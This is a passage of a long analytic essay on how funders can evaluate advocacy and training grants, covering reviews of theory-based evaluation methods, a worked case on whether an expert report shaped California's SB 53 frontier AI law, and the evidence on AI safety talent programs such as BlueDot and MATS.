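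Most of the checking can wait until a campaign is over, and the funder doesn't need to check every group. A foundation with forty grantees could choose four at random each year and pay an evaluator to study them closely, using emails and drafts that the groups already have. The other thirty-six would only have to keep their files. Judging groups by their strategic capacity would also avoid output targets, though groups could learn to look adaptable. Under either approach, a group that expects one bad finding to end its grant will hide its failures. The foundation would therefore have to renew some grants after an honest report of failure and tell its other grantees that it had.

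## How good theory-based evaluations have been in practice

A foundation that pays for close studies of a few grantees needs the evaluators' conclusions to be right more often than the grantees' own accounts. That is hard to check, and people who review finished evaluations, a practice called *meta-evaluation*, have mostly checked whether the evaluators followed their method, which is easier.

### Theories that evaluators wrote down and didn't test

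The thirty or so studies that Weiss inspected in the 1990s were probably better than average. She and Birckmayer found some by searching journals and others in a colleague's database, where his staff had coded them as having an "integrated theory". She also asked for examples on an email list for evaluators, and people who answer a request like that tend to send work they are proud of. Even so, many of them collected no data on crucial parts of their theory. Weiss mentions a program to reduce disorder in schools that was reportedly based on principles of organizational development, but its published evaluation didn't look at organizational development.

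In *Theory-Based Evaluation in Practice*, Birckmayer and Weiss (2000) examined six published evaluations closely. The evaluators did not always make clear how their data related to the program's theory, but the approach was still useful in at least some cases. For instance, it exposed unnecessary parts of a program and showed how hard it is to expand a successful pilot.

The original theory was not completely right in any of the six. Six is a small sample (if one theory in three were completely right, a random six would still include none about 9% of the time), but the finding is mildly reassuring for anyone who suspects that these methods only ever confirm the theories they test. However, finding a mistake in a theory is much easier than finding that a program achieved nothing. An evaluator can report that parents responded to a program for an unexpected reason, revise the theory, and still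 credit the program with the result.

The largest of the early reviews, *A Systematic Review of Theory-Driven Evaluation Practice from 1990 to 2009* (Coryn and colleagues, 2011), examined how closely 45 published cases from that period followed the principles set out by leading theorists. This is a fair way to find out whether evaluators do what the textbooks recommend, but an evaluator can follow every principle and still reach the wrong conclusion.

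### How much contribution analysis has been published

Evaluators have written about contribution analysis far more than they have published examples of it. Nielsen and Lemire searched ten evaluation journals for the years 2001 to 2023 and found 202 articles. They kept the 33 that explicitly applied or discussed the method and added 20 publications by Mayne. By March 2024, Google Scholar listed 593 citations of Mayne's 2001 article, while the most cited application in their summary table had 57.

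Health researchers have published even less. Buetti, Fitzgerald and colleagues searched 15 databases for peer-reviewed articles from 1999 to 2023 and found seven relevant studies (*The Use of Contribution Analysis in Evaluating Health Interventions*, 2024).

These numbers seem to conflict with Budhwani and McDavid (2017), who reviewed the literature and the difficulties of applying the method and describe it as widely used. The numbers and the description can both be true if most applications are in reports written for clients, which journal searches miss. Nielsen and Lemire acknowledge this gap and say that a review covering client reports and specialist journals might have shown much more about how people use the method.

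They coded the articles for new procedures and for ideas about causation. They did not count how often evaluators tested a rival explanation, revised a theory, or concluded that a program had made no difference. But their table gives a one-line finding for each article, and at least 19 of the articles apply the method to real cases. Thirteen of those 19 report that the method was useful, appropriate or at least workable. Two are mainly critical, including Vaessen and Raimondo's article on UNESCO's prizes, and the other four are harder to classify.

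Most people who publish an application of contribution analysis like it. This is weak evidence that the method works, because evaluators can find it useful for organizing their material without learning whether it led them to the right answer. People who found it useless also had less reason to write about it.

McDavid suggested in 2023 that some work is contribution analysis in name only. According to Nielsen and Lemire, he inferred this from the method's popularity and didn't count cases. The 169 discarded articles don't support his suggestion either, since an author can mention a method without claiming to have used it. His suspicion is still plausible, because a client who asks for contribution analysis will usually get a report with that title, and few clients could tell whether the evaluator had looked for rival explanations.

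The reviewers had a stake in the methods they reviewed. Nielsen and Lemire helped invent the Relevant Explanation Finder, and their table includes their own earlier articles. Weiss had championed theory-based evaluation for decades before she reviewed it. They have been frank about the weaknesses they found, but an outsider might have asked first how often the evaluations' conclusions are wrong.

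### How realist evaluators analyze their data

The information about realist evaluations is somewhat better. In a 2025 chapter, Nielsen and Lemire reviewed published ones and found that about nine in ten used non-experimental designs and only about six in ten applied at least one explicit technique for analyzing their data.

In the other 40%, a reader can't see how the evaluators got from their interviews to their conclusions. Those evaluators probably didn't say beforehand which findings would refute their theory, since that requires deciding how to analyze the data. So the share of evaluations that never specified such findings is probably at least 40%, and it could be much higher, because evaluators can use an explicit technique without testing anything.

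The most common technique was *thematic analysis*, which means sorting interview passages by recurring theme. Suppose an evaluator of a hospital training program finds that 20 of 30 nurses mention trust in their manager. She has learned that nurses think trust is important. To show that trust made the training work, she would have to compare wards where nurses trusted the manager with wards where they didn't, which thematic analysis doesn't require.

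Renmans and Pleguezuelo (2023), in *Methods in realist evaluation*, found a similar problem at an earlier stage. Interviews were the most common method, and evaluators often had no theory behind their choice of methods or interviewees. This defeats much of the purpose of a realist evaluation. If the theory is that a warning about smoking works best on women in their first pregnancy, the evaluator needs enough women in their first pregnancy and enough who aren't. If she interviews whoever is in the clinic that week, she may have too few of either group to test the theory.

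Renmans and Pleguezuelo also note that earlier reviews found that evaluators struggled to identify mechanisms and distinguish them from context. That isn't surprising, since "mechanism" has no settled meaning. As a result, two evaluators studying the same program could classify the same fact differently, one as a mechanism and the other as context, which would make their results hard to combine.

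### Sixty-five evaluations in France

In *Try again. Fail again. Fail better*, Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère (2019) assessed the quality of 65 of the 80 evaluations that France launched between 2012 and 2017 under a single government program, Modernisation of Public Action. The program was supposed to make evaluation the main instrument for reforming national policy. Most reviewers instead start from what journals have published.

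The evaluations put great emphasis on being used, but the early ones lacked basic features such as evaluation questions or an *intervention logic*, which is roughly a theory of change. An evaluation without a question can't be right or wrong about much, so these early reports fell short of a standard far lower than any in the literature on contribution analysis. The evaluations improved over time.

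Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère then chose eight of the evaluations and applied ten empirical tests from contribution analysis and process tracing to see how each had been used. Some had led to reform and some hadn't, and the routes to reform were varied and sometimes unexpected. Including evaluations that didn't lead to reform is a strength, since most case studies of influence start from a success. But the tests come from the same family of methods whose reliability is in doubt, so they aren't an independent check on those methods.

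### Whether the verdicts are right

*A decade of research on evaluation* (2017) identified 257 studies of evaluation in 14 journals between 2005 and 2014, and most were descriptive. A descriptive study can show in great detail how evaluators work without testing whether their conclusions are true.

A funder can treat an evaluator's verdict as evidence with its own likelihood ratio. Suppose evaluators conclude that a program made a difference in 95% of the cases where it did. The value of that verdict then depends on how often they reach it for programs that made no difference. The table assumes even odds, before the evaluation, that a program made a difference.

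| Share of useless programs that evaluators credit | Likelihood ratio of a favorable verdict | Chance the program made a difference, after a favorable verdict | The same, after an unfavorable verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 83% | 6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 66% | 9% |
| 80% | 1.2 | 54% | 20% |

If Patton is right that evaluators will hardly ever find "no contribution", the last row is the realistic one, and a favorable report should barely change the funder's mind. The first row might be realistic if the evaluators test their claims rigorously. The funder can't tell which row applies from how many evaluators wrote a theory of change or drew up an evidence table.

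Comparing theory-based verdicts with randomized trials of the same programs would be one way to judge their accuracy. Two evaluations described earlier allow a similar comparison, but with statistical analyses rather than randomized trials. In Bangladesh, a statistical comparison of children inside and outside the nutrition project agreed with a step-by-step check of the project's assumptions. But the evaluators who checked the assumptions already knew that the project had disappointed, so they knew roughly what they had to explain. In Tanzania, the evaluators concluded at one point that the lobbying program's impact was high, while a statistical analysis of a few of the policy changes gave mixed results. However, the survey data were so erratic that the statistics were no more reliable than the interviews.

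A cleaner test would keep the evaluators from seeing the trial's results. Suppose researchers randomize a farming program across a large number of villages, and incomes rise in 50% of the villages that got it and 30% of those that didn't. If the program never held any village back, then 30 of every 50 improved villages in the program would have improved anyway. The share that improved because of the program is

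**(0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4**

Now an evaluator picks ten improved villages in the program at random, studies each by process tracing or contribution analysis, and judges whether it would have improved without the program. She should credit the program in about four. If she credits it in nine, she is almost certainly giving it too much credit, because only about one random sample in 600 would contain nine or more villages that improved because of the program.

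The trial can show that she credited the program in too many villages, but not which ones she got wrong. She also has to answer the counterfactual question, which is whether the outcome would have happened without the program. The program could have contributed in seven of the ten villages even if, in three of those seven, a second program would have been enough without it. Funders should want to know how well evaluators answer both questions, since many funders will read "the program contributed" as "the outcome would not have happened without the program."

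Evaluators use these methods mainly where trials are impossible, so a good score on village programs might not carry over to work on legislation. A bad score would be more informative, because an evaluator who gives too much credit to a farming program, where she can visit the fields and faces little politics, is unlikely to do better with a bill that six organizations claim to have passed.

### How favorable results get selected

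Some completed evaluations are not published, which makes the published record hard to interpret. The organization that commissioned a report often decides whether to release it, and it has more reason to release praise than criticism. EY's *2026 Barometer of Public Policy Evaluation* (2026), a survey by a consulting firm, suggests that governments' failure to publish evaluations also makes it harder for them to carry out the recommendations.

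If half of 200 evaluations cover programs that made a difference, the middle row of the table implies 145 favorable reports and 55 unfavorable ones. If commissioners publish 60% of the favorable reports and 20% of the unfavorable ones, 87 favorable and 11 unfavorable reports become public. Then 89% of published evaluations are favorable, although only half of the evaluated programs worked.

This kind of selection did not make a favorable report less likely to be correct. Of the 145 favorable reports, 95 (66%) were correct, and of the 87 that were published, 57 (also 66%) were correct. The shares match because the commissioners chose what to publish by its verdict and knew no more about the truth than the evaluators did. Selective publication mostly misleads people who count reports, for example to estimate how often advocacy works or how often contribution analysis finds a failure.

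Selection before the report is written is worse, because it makes each verdict less reliable. A likely success may be chosen as the case to study, as happened at the World Bank. Selection can also affect who does the evaluation. Weiss noticed that people often adopt a theory-based approach because they designed the program themselves. Researchers at Arizona State University, for instance, developed a program for children who had lost a parent and then evaluated whether it changed the four influences it targeted, such as the surviving parent's warmth. A designer knows the theory better than anyone and has good reason to improve the program, but she also has years of work invested in its success.

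Outside evaluators can be affected too, even if nobody asks them for a favorable report. Suppose half the evaluators in a market are lenient and report success 90% of the time, and the other half are strict and report it 50% of the time. Commissioners rehire an evaluator 90% of the time after a report of success and 50% of the time after a report of failure. The chance of being rehired after any one report is then

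**lenient: 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86**

**strict: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70**

After five rounds, 47% of the lenient evaluators but only 17% of the strict ones are still in business, so nearly three-quarters of those left are lenient. This could happen even if every commissioner sincerely believed she had rehired the people who understood her program best.

Medical researchers deal with some of this by registering trials before they start, so anyone can see which trials' results were never reported. Funders could do the same for evaluations by publishing a list when they sign the contracts, with the question each evaluator must answer. In the French initiative, 80 evaluations had been launched under one program, so Delahais and Lacouette-Fougère had a known list and could study most of them, including the poor ones that no journal would have printed.

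A list doesn't stop commissioners from hiring lenient evaluators. To prevent that, someone other than the program's managers has to choose and pay the evaluator. A foundation that picks four of its forty grantees at random each year is already well placed to do this, since random selection also keeps it from choosing likely successes. If it published all four reports regardless of their findings, it would have forty after ten years, and readers could tell from the share that reported no contribution whether its evaluators were able to reach that conclusion.

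## Assessing AI policy work through the case of California's SB 53

Because the hospital law is invented, its evaluator could always find the evidence the example needed. For a real law, she has to rely on whatever records exist. California's Senate Bill 53 is a good test case because the state publishes dated versions of its bills and long committee analyses. The law covers companies that train *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. All of them must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents to the state, and the largest must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Three months before the bill passed, experts whom the governor had asked for advice recommended much of this in a report. The narrow question for an evaluator is whether that report shaped the law's provisions.

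### From veto to law

State senator Scott Wiener had tried a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. According to the July analysis of SB 53 by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. A new state board would have overseen them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to singling out models by size and cost, and wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

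He also asked three experts from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace to lead a working group. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took no position on any bill.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 29, 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| January 7, 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
| March 18 | The working group publishes a draft report |
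| March 27 | Wiener amends the bill, which still covers only whistleblowers and CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster |
| June 17 | The working group publishes its final report |
| July 8 | Wiener adds safety protocols, transparency reports and incident reporting |
| July 16 | An Assembly committee adds outside audits and a revenue threshold |
| September 5 | Wiener drops the audits and narrows much of the rest |
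| September 29 | Newsom signs the bill |

The dates of the bill's versions come from PRIA's *Artificial intelligence*, a page that tracks the bill, and the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) describes what the March 27 version contained.

The order of events passes a hoop test, since the main disclosure rules came three weeks after the final report, but it isn't strong evidence. The draft report had been public for sixteen weeks by then, and Wiener could have had his text ready and waited for the final report before releasing it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) mentions that many observers were waiting for the working group, so everyone involved knew when the report was coming.

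### How the report could have shaped the bill

A process theory of change for the report's influence might run like this:

- Newsom commissions a report, because he has just vetoed a bill for lacking evidence.
- The working group recommends more disclosure, incident reporting, outside assessment and protection for whistleblowers, because it finds that companies reveal too little about their models.
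- Wiener's drafters put these into SB 53, because Newsom would find it awkward to veto his own experts' advice.
- Committee staff compare the bill with the report and ask for what is missing, because they want it to go further.
- Newsom signs, because the bill is narrower than the last one and follows the report.

The reasons in the last three steps are guesses.

There are at least five rival explanations. Wiener could have reused text from SB 1047, copied what companies already did voluntarily, accepted terms that industry lobbyists proposed, or modeled the provisions on European rules. The bill's three sponsoring groups, Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action, could also have pressed for these provisions regardless of what the experts wrote.

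Two more possible explanations belong on the list. New York's legislature had recently passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, which required published safety plans and incident reports. Newsom's veto message could also have led to both the report and the narrower bill, since a senator who wanted the governor's signature could have seen from the message alone that he should ask for less.

Several of these could also have influenced SB 53 through the report, in which Bommasani and colleagues discuss SB 1047, the European Union's AI Act, the New York bill and the companies' own safety frameworks. If the working group took an idea from the AI Act and California legislators then took it from the report, both the Act and the report contributed.

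### Comparing the texts

| Provision | What the texts and dates show | Test of the claim that it came from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Protection for whistleblowers | In the bill before the draft report came out, and in SB 1047 before that | Fails a hoop test |
| Disclosures about outside testing | The July bill lists the same three details as the report, in the same order | Passes a smoking-gun test, but only for the July version |
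| Incident reporting | Arrives after the report, with the report's mix of compulsory and voluntary reports | Passes a hoop test, and the mix is somewhat distinctive |
| Revenue threshold | The report warns against thresholds based on a company's size, and the committee cites Anthropic | Fails a hoop test, and a rival passes a stronger one |

AGORA's *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)*, an entry in an archive of AI legislation, summarizes a copy of the bill collected on March 5. That version already barred companies from punishing employees who disclose AI risks. The working group's draft report came out thirteen days later, so it can't be the source of that protection, though it could have influenced later changes. The early text also included CalCompute, which had been in Wiener's older bill, SB 1047. He was clearly reusing parts of that bill, and the working group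 treated funding for research computing as outside its remit.

Companies often let outsiders test a model before release. Bommasani and colleagues wanted the public to know how much time and access these testers had, whether they were independent, and whether the company limited what they could reveal. The July 8 bill required companies to publish the same three details in the same order, and added any constraints on the assessment itself. None of the rival explanations accounts for this match well. A drafter working from SB 1047 would have written about auditors, and one copying company practice would have had no reason to choose these three details in this order.

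A second match is nearly as strong as evidence. The working group advised judging any threshold by how early a company can tell whether it is covered, how easy the threshold is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. The July bill directed the state's attorney general to consider the same three things, again in the same order, when updating the definition of a large developer. A skeptic who starts with a 20% chance that the drafters used the report, and gives the two matches together a likelihood ratio of 30, should end up at about 88%.

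The most likely remaining alternative is that the working group and Wiener's office drew on a common source. The working group received more than 60 comments on its draft, at least a quarter of them from nonprofits and other civil society groups. An advocate could have sent the same list to the working group and to Wiener's office.

By September, most of the first match between the report and the bill had disappeared. The signed law requires large developers to provide only a summary that includes the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) said the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns", and printed a letter from three business associations that thanked Wiener for changing the transparency summaries. Bargaining with industry therefore probably removed the clearest trace of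 the report from the bill. An evaluator who compared the report only with the final law would have missed that trace.

**Incident reporting.** SB 1047 and the New York bill both required developers to report incidents, so the basic idea could have reached SB 53 without the working group. The report suggested combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, and SB 53 does this by letting any member of the public report an incident. That is decent evidence of influence but not a smoking gun, because, as Bommasani and colleagues themselves point out, the federal cybersecurity agency already accepts both kinds.

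The report also advised starting with a narrow set of reportable harms. The September amendments narrowed the set, mostly to incidents in which someone is hurt. We would expect this change whether legislators were following the report or responding to industry pressure, so it doesn't help show which influenced them.

The committee that added a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to SB 53 noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had recently mentioned that figure in its transparency proposal. Few documents name a company as the source of a number in a bill, so this is close to a smoking gun for industry influence. Wiener later raised the figure to $500 million. The bill's other threshold, 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, matches one in SB 1047 and is ten times the European figure, so Europe is less likely to be its source.

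Both sides quoted the report in this argument. The committee justified the revenue test with a passage about the weaknesses of computing power as a measure. The business associations, who opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it further, quoted the report's warning against thresholds based on company size. Bommasani and colleagues had also written that a revenue exemption might suit a policy meant to protect startups. Because the report could be quoted in support of either side, a quotation from it is only weak, "straw-in-the-wind" evidence that it influenced the bill.

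The same goes for the many statements that credit the report. The legislature's findings in AGORA's copy of the September bill name it, and the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* describes the bill as enacting the working group's recommendations. Newsom had commissioned the report, so the bill's supporters had good reason to praise it in public whether or not they had used it. Together, their statements should count as one weak piece of evidence.

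The report very probably shaped the wording of the July amendments, and probably some of what Newsom signed, such as the channel for public reports. Whether California would have had a disclosure law without the report is much less certain, because the veto message had already pointed Wiener toward a narrower bill.

### What the record leaves out

The biggest gap is between July 17 and September 5, when the bill lost its audits, its protection for contractors and nine-tenths of its maximum fine. The most interesting loss is the audits, which the committee had added in July, citing both the report and the New York bill. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reported that the committee added them despite the industry's objections. A hearing transcript from CalMatters, a news organization, attributes the final amendments to negotiations with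 the governor's administration and "stakeholders". It doesn't show which stakeholder asked for what, or whether Newsom made his signature conditional on any of the changes.

One of the bill's sponsors told the same hearing that the final version was closer to the working group's recommendations. The committee's own list of changes makes this hard to accept. The new version added a basic transparency report for smaller developers but dropped the audits, even though the committee considered them in line with the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation.

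San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that Wiener, asked just after the bill passed, could not recall the reasons for the late amendments. His office said it was unable to name the people and organizations involved. If the bill's author can't reconstruct the bargaining within weeks, an evaluator has little hope of doing so from interviews two years later. This is a strong argument for debriefing advocates straight after each busy period.

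A few private documents could settle most of the open questions. The most useful would be a dated draft of the July amendments. If it contained the three details about outside testing before the working group published them, the smoking-gun evidence would point to someone else's influence.

### What an advocacy group could claim

Suppose one of the three sponsors tells its funder that it helped pass SB 53. This contribution claim is easy to believe, because the group's name is on the bill and the group worked on it for months. But the evidence that the July wording came from the report is also evidence that it didn't come from the group, unless the group had influenced the report.

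The group could check this by looking for anything it requested in its comments on the March draft that first appears in the June version. It could then compare the wording, just as the evaluator compared the report with the bill. The working group lists its main revisions, which include a discussion of whistleblower protections for people who aren't employees. It summarized the comments without naming anyone, but some commenters published their own.

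The sponsors claim less than this in their public statements. Encode AI (2025) announced in July that the amendments would codify the working group's recommendations. In a letter that the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) reprinted, Secure AI Project and its allies matched four recommendations to provisions in the bill. The letter is useful for finding passages to compare, but they wrote it to win votes and did not test rival explanations. It also describes powers for the attorney general that the September amendments had already removed.

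A funder should also ask what would have happened without this group. Wiener had already taken one AI safety bill to the governor. SB 53 had two other sponsors and dozens of supporters, including labor unions and eventually Anthropic. Some version of the bill would quite likely have passed even if one of these groups had stayed out, so a careful group would claim credit for particular clauses rather than the whole law.

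The group's best case for its influence might even be the changes that the bill's opponents failed to get. In September the business associations were still asking for a 60-day period to correct violations and objecting to the whistleblower rules and to the quarterly summaries of risks from companies' internal use of their models. Wiener made no further amendments. If the group has dated notes showing that he was ready to give way on one of these points and changed his mind after a call from its staff, that would be strong evidence. The obvious rival explanation is that the session was about to end and nobody had time for another round of amendments.

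Notes from private conversations with legislators are hard to publish. Legislators who find their conversations in a grant report may stop having them, and opponents can use the report to portray a bill as the work of outside money. But if a group can cite confidentiality whenever its funder asks for proof, none of its claims can be shown to be false. A reasonable compromise is to let an independent evaluator read the documents in confidence and publish only her verdict, the type of evidence behind it and the rival explanations she considered. She should choose which documents to read, because a group that chooses them itself is likely to leave out unfavorable evidence, such as emails that nobody answered.

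### Did companies change what they do?

Of three claims that a funder might care about, the easiest to establish is that the work changed the law's text. The next is that the law changed how companies behave. The best rival explanation is that companies were already following similar practices, and it comes from the law's supporters. In its letter backing the bill, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already follow, and named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having similar approaches. Secure AI Project called the duties minimal compared with what companies were already doing voluntarily.

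A safety framework that one of these companies published in 2026, the law's first year in force, is therefore almost worthless as evidence that the law worked. The company would probably have published one anyway. An evaluator should look for things that companies had no habit of doing before:

- a first framework from a company that had never published one
- a published justification within 30 days of any material change to a framework
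- an anonymous channel for staff concerns, with monthly updates to the person who raised one
- regular summaries to the state of the risks from models that a company uses only internally

Outsiders can see the first two. The last goes to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence, and incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the office must give the legislature a yearly summary of incidents that combines the reports and removes the names. A low count in the summary could mean that companies had few incidents or that they didn't report them. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines.

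Anthropic also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety disclosures as competition grew. If so, the law's main effect would be to prevent those cuts, so an evaluator might see no change in disclosures even if the law was working. She could partly test for this by comparing topics the law covers with topics it doesn't. If companies kept describing their catastrophic-risk tests in detail but disclosed less about training data, that would suggest the law was preventing cuts. Other laws cover training data too, so she would have to choose the comparison carefully.

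The law could also have made frameworks worse. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so it has a reason to promise less. That fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it, but a public finding of broken promises could hurt the company more. To test whether frameworks got worse, an evaluator could take each company's frameworks from 2025 and 2026, hide the dates, and ask independent readers to count the commitments specific enough for an outsider to tell if the company broke them.

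### Did the law reduce risk?

The hardest claim is that the change in behavior made a catastrophe less likely. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving a frontier model. Suppose the yearly chance of such an incident was 2% and the law halved it. The chance of ten years without one would rise from 82% to 90%, so ten quiet years would have a likelihood ratio of

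**0.99¹⁰ / 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 1.1**

in favor of the law. Fifty quiet years would give only about 1.7. These figures generously assume that the risk would otherwise have stayed constant, although the technology changes every few months.

So nobody will learn from the number of catastrophes whether the law worked, and an evaluator has to look for the steps by which disclosure could make people safer. An outside researcher might read a published assessment, find a flaw in the test, and get the company to fix it before release. An incident report from one developer might lead another to close the same security hole. Either event would leave emails and dates, and one well-documented case would show that the law can reduce risk, though not by how much. An evaluator should also look for signs that disclosure did harm, since the business associations warned that the summaries held by the state would attract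 hackers and foreign governments.

A grant to a sponsoring group made the world safer by this route only if all three claims are true. If each has an even chance once the one before it is true, the chance that all three are true is one in eight. The grant could still be a very good use of money if the harm is large enough. But that expected-value argument relies mostly on guesses about the last two claims, and even the best comparison of drafts supports only the first.

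## Assessing programs that bring people into AI safety

Programs that train people to work on AI safety are easier to test than a single law like SB 53. They turn away thousands of applicants a year, and evaluators could compare those applicants with the people who got in.

Some of these programs are introductory courses. Others are fellowships that pay people to do research for a few months, usually under a mentor. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) puts total spending on them at at least $70 million.

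### From applicant to lower risk

| Step | Causal link assumption | What programs have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit | Able people apply who would not have found the field alone | Application numbers, and surveys of what influenced people |
| Train | Participants learn more than they would have elsewhere | Satisfaction and self-reported skills |
| Place | Alumni get jobs that no equally good person would have filled | The share of alumni in the field |
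| Produce useful work | More people means better research or policy | Papers, citations and new organizations |
| Reduce risk | The work makes AI safer by more than it speeds AI up | Nothing |

Thomas-Walters, a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety, audited 17 programs. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Ryan Kidd, who helps run the mentoring program MATS, commented on her post that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail but has not released the results. The post prompted ML4Good, which runs training programs, to publish its own assessment and plan a comparison group for its next intake.

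### BlueDot's 123 alumni

BlueDot Impact received 450 applications for its 2022 course on AI alignment and offered places to 342 people. *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 18 of them were already working on AI safety when they were accepted, and that 123 (36%, not the 37% BlueDot gives) were doing so roughly full-time about two years later. Staff looked each person up online and surveyed alumni in January 2024, but the write-up gives neither the survey's wording nor its response rate. The evaluation's best feature is that it counts everyone who was offered a place, including those who dropped out.

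Of the 105 newcomers to the field, 85 had said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot claims only to have helped these 85 get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes that "most of the 20" would not be in the field without the course, though its conclusion counts all 20. So the claim that the course added people to the field applies to at most 6% of those offered a place. At £440 per student, the course cost about £1,200 for each alumnus now in the field and at least £7,500 for each one BlueDot thinks it added.

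Even 20 could be too many. People's plans in January 2022 are a poor guide to what they would have been doing in 2024, because ChatGPT came out in between and got many people thinking about AI. It could also be too few, since some of the 85 might have given up without the course. BlueDot could have learned more by running the same online search on the 108 applicants it turned away. They were probably less suited to the field to begin with, so the comparison would have been biased in the course's favor. Finding nearly as many of them in AI safety jobs would therefore have suggested that the course made little difference.

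### What MATS alumni report

MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programs in 2024, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of those who replied, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or control research and 29% were doing alignment research independently, so 78% were in the field. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the people who didn't reply were in the field, to 90%, if all of them were.

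The survey also asked what MATS had contributed to each outcome. The answers included "Probably no version of this would have happened otherwise", the same statement with "possibly", and statements that MATS had sped the outcome up. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without the program. Only 68% had published anything, so this must be 78% of a smaller group. MATS also pooled the two answers, which hides most of the information. If "probably" means a 70% chance and "possibly" a 20% chance, the program was responsible for between 16% and 55% of this group's publications, depending on how many people chose each answer.

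Thomas-Walters also notes that 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated would probably have found their way into the field anyway. That is possible, but people also offer to work unpaid when they think an opportunity is much better than their alternatives, so this answer is only weak, "straw in the wind" evidence for her conclusion.

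A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies. MATS warns that people chose whether to take part and that the results skew toward successful alumni. It gives no response rate, but a January 2026 podcast interview with Kidd, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, mentions 446 alumni, so perhaps three in ten replied. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 people chose better skills, 30 a stronger resume, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The accompanying text says skills came up less often than connections, which contradicts these counts. A resume or a reference may help one candidate beat another without making either a better researcher.

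In a 2026 recruitment notice, MATS states that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security. Clay reviewed more than 600 profiles of people from nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found a similar share, though he had no formal definition of working in the field. Neither figure shows how many of these people would be working in the field without the programs.

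### Surveying people who are already in the field

A funder can also start from people doing the work and ask how they got there. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes two such surveys, from 2020 and 2023. In the second, 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, listed the four biggest influences on their careers without prompting. Sixty percent named a program or organization that her team was funding. Respondents named university groups most often (25%), followed by the career advisers 80,000 Hours (20%). Only six people named MATS and only five named the online version of the course BlueDot ran, but both were still young.

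Asking without prompts is much better than asking "How much did we help you?" But the sample leaves out everyone who joined a university group and then went into another field, such as banking. If most students interested in the subject join a group, most people in the field will have belonged to one, even if the groups change nobody's mind. The survey is still evidence against the idea that careers are too chaotic for anyone to influence, which was Bergal's main reason for citing it.

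### Why alumni can't settle the question

All of these people have to guess what they would have done without the program, and they have reason to be generous to one that paid them and introduced them to their friends. A NextBillion article describes a similar problem with a service that advised farmers. The farmers thought well of the service, but an evaluation that included a randomized trial found that it had not improved their knowledge of good farming. If people can misjudge whether they learned something, they are unlikely to be better at guessing which job they would otherwise have.

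The applicants were also interested in AI safety before they arrived. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, which the camp commissioned, Holton and Yagudin (2024) acknowledge that participants who seem to have made a leap into the field may not have needed the camp.

Several programs can also claim credit for the same person. Clay found that over 10% of fellows had gone on to another fellowship. Marius Hobbhahn told MATS that Apollo Research, the organization he founded to test AI models for deception, "would counterfactually not exist without MATS". By Bergal's account, before he joined MATS he had received a book on superintelligence in 2015, taken a master's degree and started a PhD to prepare for AI safety work, and won a grant for that work in 2022. The book, the grant and MATS may each have been necessary, in which case adding up their separate impacts would count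 his work more than once. The outcome MATS claims also matters, because Hobbhahn would almost certainly have worked in AI safety without the program, but he may well be right that he wouldn't have started Apollo.

### Comparing people who got in with people who didn't

Evaluators can do much better than this. *Should I apply to a 3.5% acceptance rate fellowship?* takes its title from Pivotal's acceptance rate. MATS had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 intake and made about 120 offers. With so many applicants, plenty of those just below the cutoff must be about as good as those just above it.

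The strongest design is a lottery near the cutoff. A program could admit its 90 best applicants outright, then fill the last 30 places by drawing names from the next 60 on the list. The 30 losers would show what the 30 winners would have done without the program. If 40% of losers and 60% of winners ended up in the field, the evaluator would need about 100 people in each group, or between three and four intakes, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 10 percentage points would take nearly 400 in each group, so programs would have to pool their results.

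A *regression discontinuity* design compares applicants just above a cutoff score with those just below it, so it doesn't require a lottery. Thomas-Walters recommends this because programs already hold the scores, and an evaluator can look up most people's careers online. She adds that programs would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data. The design needs even more people than a lottery does, since only those close to the cutoff are useful.

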